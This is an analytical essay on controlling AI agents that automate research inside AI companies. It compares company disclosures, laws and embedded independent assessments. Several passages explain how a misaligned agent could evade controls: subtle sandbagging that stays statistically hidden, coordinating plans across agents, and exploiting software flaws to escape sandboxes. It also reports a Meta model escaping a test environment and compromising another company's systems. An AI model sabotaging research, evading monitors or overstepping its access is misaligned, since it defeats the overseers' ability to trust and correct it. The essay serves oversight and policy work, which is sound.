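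Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes how harm could arise. Apollo, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, defines loss of control as a situation in which humans no longer control an AI system and its impacts. It treats the automation of AI companies' own research as a leading hypothesis about how this could happen. Such a map can help a company find threats it has overlooked. But including a threat is no evidence that today's agents would carry it out, so the map should carry less weight than METR's tests in judging present risk.

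### What gets past all five controls

The hardest attack to block consists of many small acts of poor work. Suppose an agent's experiments normally fail 10% of the time for innocent reasons, and a misaligned version makes them fail 12% of the time. Each failure looks ordinary. A company would need to compare about 3,800 tasks from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

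A large company has that many tasks, but it also needs a baseline of honest work, and a new model's tasks differ from the old one's. Anthropic says that research areas vary so much in difficulty that it isn't confident it could detect this attack by comparing performance between them. Reading the agent's reasoning may not help either, because an agent can do a slightly worse job without an elaborate plan. In February, Anthropic relied mainly on its finding that the model probably wasn't inclined to do this. It gave much less weight to people's continued involvement in all critical safety research. It thought this involvement made deliberately poor work unlikely to more than quadruple the time a given experiment took, but it expected this protection to weaken as automation increased.

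A company can mix tasks with known answers into an agent's work, and have a different model or a person repeat its most important experiments. Both measures take research time. Neither shows whether an error came from deliberate sabotage or lack of skill, but the company should distrust the results in either case.

Permitted actions can combine into a forbidden result, especially when many agents contribute. Anthropic argued that a harmful plan would be hard to spread among its agents because they communicate in plain text that employees and monitors can read, so somebody would probably come across a plan that reached hundreds of agents over a few days. Events at OpenAI only partly support this argument, because staff did come across the agents' message board in June but let the test continue. Noticing an unusual exchange helps little unless someone has the information to recognize it as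 part of something larger and the authority to act on it.

Approvers can also be deceived by work that is plausible but wrong. For most changes, evidence from a source other than the author helps. For research conclusions, such evidence may not exist, because the error can lie in what the agent chose to test.

Senior people who can change the rules pose a different problem, which the risk reports hardly address. Anthropic's sabotage report excludes threats in which deliberate harm by humans plays a central role, so its ratings don't cover an executive who directs agents to do something improper. Such an executive once needed employees to do the work, and any of them could object or report it. Agents may remove that check, which makes it more important to have an approver the executive can't dismiss.

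Least privilege and isolation block an attack only if the agent can't exploit a flaw in the software that enforces them. METR lists finding unknown software flaws among the tasks agents already do well, and against an agent with that skill, each "blocks" in the table becomes "slows". Independent layers force the agent to find several flaws, and removing shared services leaves it fewer places to look. Agents are weak at stealth for now, so one that breaks through a barrier may set off an alert, and the company then has to stop it before it gets through the next one.

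## What companies disclose and who can check it

Judging which control stops which attack means assuming that the controls work as designed. Staff at an AI company can test that assumption, but outsiders depend on what the company publishes, what it must report by law and, since 2026, a few visits by independent evaluators.

### What five companies have published

A safety framework sets out what a company promises to do as its models become more capable. In a risk report, the company argues that the risk from its current models is acceptable. A system card describes how the company tested a particular model. For example, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes a 24-hour review before the model's internal release, including checks for deliberate underperformance on tests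 of dangerous capabilities. Such a review may catch a dangerous model, but it doesn't show what the model's agents can open or change.

The table compares five companies on four questions. "None found" means we found no disclosure. The company may well have the control, or may have described it somewhere less prominent.

| Company | Are agents' permissions described? | Is sign-off required for named actions? | Is log coverage stated? | Has anyone outside tested it? |
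|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partly: sandboxes and lists of allowed websites, but only some agents are sandboxed | Yes, for access to model weights | Yes, the share monitors read, by type of traffic | METR tested part of the monitoring |
| OpenAI | Partly: isolation for workloads that run model-written code | Yes, for research model weights, as of 2024 | Yes, monitors cover about 99.9% of internal coding traffic | METR and Redwood studied agents' behavior after the July incident, not the controls in general |
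| Google DeepMind | None found for internal agents, though Google has published an "aspirational" design | None found for agents, though a 2019 rule covers changes to Google's live systems | None found, though it has a monitoring roadmap | None found |
| Meta | None found, though its framework limits which people can access high-risk models | None found | None found | None found |
| xAI | None found | Changes to Grok's prompt, since 2025 | None found | None found |

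Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed the most, but their coverage figures show how much activity a monitor reads, not how much the company records. Neither company appears to have said how many of its agents can reach its most sensitive assets.

METR knows somewhat more than the public does. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered METR's detailed questionnaire about capabilities, internal use and monitoring, and let METR publish its conclusions without their approval. But the questionnaire didn't test the companies' controls, and a company's silence about problems doesn't show that its controls work. In August 2026, NPR reported that a misconfigured test environment had let one of Meta's models reach the internet and compromise another company's systems.

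Even a detailed framework may commit a company to little about permissions. To guard against sabotage by misaligned models, Anthropic recommends that the industry use internal compartmentalization, restrictions and code review. Its own plan is to describe its models' capabilities, its monitoring and the overall risk in its risk reports. It also expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Readers can therefore hold Anthropic to publishing a report more easily than to limiting what its agents can access.

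### What the laws require

The table summarizes the main legal duties on internal use and whether they extend to agents' permissions.

| Law or code | Main duty | Does it reach internal agents' permissions? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk from internal use, and send the state regular summaries | Only as far as the company's plan covers them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, plus registration with the state | Only as far as the company's plan covers them |
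| EU Code of Practice | Protect models against insiders, and report security measures | Partly, through sandboxing and reports on new tools |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Publish a plan, and hire an independent auditor every year | Probably only where the plan covers them, but an outsider checks |

California's governor approved the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025, and Digital Policy Alert says it came into force on January 1, 2026. The plan that the law requires companies to publish must explain how they secure unreleased weights, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It must also cover risks from internal use "resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic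 risk from internal use, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). These summaries are confidential, so the public does not see them.

Delaney and colleagues note that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a company to follow its own plan but set no minimum standard for it. A vague plan is therefore easy to comply with. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), so a company takes a legal risk if it overstates its safeguards, but not necessarily if it doesn't mention them.

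Whether California can enforce a promise may also depend on which document contains it. Anthropic's scaling policy says that the company addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks, so readers can't assume that the state could enforce every promise in the better-known scaling policy.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies several weaknesses that bear on permissions. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a company to review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. Suppose a team gives its agents one new permission a week. No single change may look important enough to report, yet by the next summary the agents may have access to a dozen more systems. Regulators get summaries rather than test data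 or logs, so they can't independently check what the summaries say.

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). As Kwon and Casper described it in January 2026, soon after the governor signed it, the law required large developers to register and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Through registration, the state learns which companies the law covers, but not what systems they run internally. Unlike California's law, New York's had no protections for whistleblowers.

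The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Companies can comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) or in another way (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). The code comes closest to treating an agent as an insider, because its section on insider threats includes theft and sabotage "carried out by models".

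ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists four requirements in that part of the code:

- background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to read or change unreleased weights or the systems that manage them;
- training in how to recognize and report insider threats;
- sandboxes around models, to make it harder for a model to copy itself out;
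- checks of training data for signs of tampering.

The sandboxes limit agents directly. The background checks cover only people, although an agent with the same access to weights could do the same damage.

The code can also cover changes in permissions. A company that follows it must update its report to the EU's AI Office when a model's capabilities change materially, and the code gives "access to additional tools" as one example. But the company judges what is material, and the detailed reports are due only when it places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that building a model into a tool for the company's own use may count as placing it on the market, which would bring most internal agents within the rules, but nobody has tested this reading.

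Illinois' SB 315, from 2026, addresses the lack of verification most directly. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that large developers hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance". The audit covers the duties in the law, but the law lets each company decide much of what its plan says. If the plan doesn't say what agents can access, the auditor may have nothing to check their permissions against.

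### What a useful report would contain

Delaney and colleagues, most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose a single reporting standard for California, New York and the EU. It goes well beyond the legal minimum. On permissions, a report would explain:

- whether models can run commands or change code, and with what privileges;
- how much model-written code reaches production without human review;
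- whether a model can increase its own access;
- how the company limits the damage a misbehaving model could do, and how trustworthy any models that enforce those limits are.

It would also give the results of security tests in which the model has the same access as in its real work. If a company leaves something out, it should explain why, because otherwise readers can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. These explanations would leave far fewer cells marked "None found" in the comparison of companies.

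The standard calls for an updated report within 14 days when a new model or a serious incident undermines the company's argument for safety. This rule would suit permissions better than a three-month schedule, since a company can change permissions in minutes.

Regulators would receive information about human insiders in a confidential annex, including how many people have each kind of access to a model and which operations need multi-party authorization. It makes sense to keep details such as the approvers' names secret, because they could help someone planning a theft. Keeping the existence of a rule secret is harder to justify, since Anthropic and OpenAI have already published their rules for model weights. Delaney and colleagues add that companies should consider whether a misbehaving model could read the published report.

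### Embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get much the same access to a company's systems, staff and documents as an employee, usually while working in its offices. Other industries have used similar arrangements for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant.

Charnock and colleagues describe how evaluators could test permissions and isolation. Evaluators could compare what an agent can reach with what its task requires, and check whether it can obtain more credentials, data or computing power than it should. They could also review who approved each increase in access. To test isolation, they could have a capable model try to escape a working sandbox, or see how far an agent would get after taking over a supporting service, such as the one that supplies software packages. They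 could also measure how long an escape goes unnoticed.

A company could build a replica for remote testing, but an outsider would struggle to confirm that it matches the live system, and both change constantly. METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 shows the advantage of inside access. METR found a flaw in how the monitoring system decided which traffic to cover, which it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found that calls to subagents, the agents that other agents start, went unmonitored, a bug Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours.

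METR and Redwood's review at OpenAI took six days on site instead of the planned two. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. Charnock and colleagues know of no embedded assessment of permissions and security controls.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving an outside team ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk staff. Under his proposal, Anthropic could redact sensitive material but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavorable. Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to giving evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without making a commitment. Anthropic has a policy proposal due on December 15, 2026, which would be a natural place to set out the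 terms.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The evaluators would control the text of the reports and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board.

### Secrecy, legal exposure and too few evaluators

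Companies may object that evaluators working in their offices will learn secrets they don't need, perhaps by overhearing a conversation. Companies can address much of this concern by treating evaluators as they should treat agents, with narrow permissions, logged activity and limits on what they can take away. Evaluators could also agree not to join a competitor for a period. Certain senior US bank examiners, for instance, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With such limits, evaluators might be less of a risk than employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival. But if the company controls every login and notebook, it can also keep evaluators from finding unexpected problems.

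Legal exposure is harder to remove. An evaluator might find that a control doesn't work after the company has publicly said that it does, and a court could demand the evaluator's findings. A US federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing them.

Contracts can protect evaluators from lawsuits over agreed tests and require them to warn the company when someone demands their records. A company could also insist on an exit clause that lets it block publication. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but the public would then see mostly favorable reports. Charnock and colleagues accept that companies will have to bear much of the legal and reputational risk, because an assessment that can't reveal anything embarrassing gives little assurance.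 Making assessments compulsory would at least stop companies from avoiding that risk by refusing to be assessed.

The shortage of evaluators may be the most serious practical obstacle. Few organizations can do this work, and staff who move to it have less time for testing models before release. Shared contracts and methods would save some time, and Charnock and colleagues expect demand to attract more evaluators eventually. If the five companies in the table each hosted two evaluators, the minimum at a nuclear plant, they would need only ten. But METR's pilot took one evaluator three weeks and covered only part of one company's monitoring. Each team would also have to cover permissions, isolation and the models' alignment. Evaluators who stay for years may also grow close to the staff they assess. Rotating them would reduce that risk but require more people.
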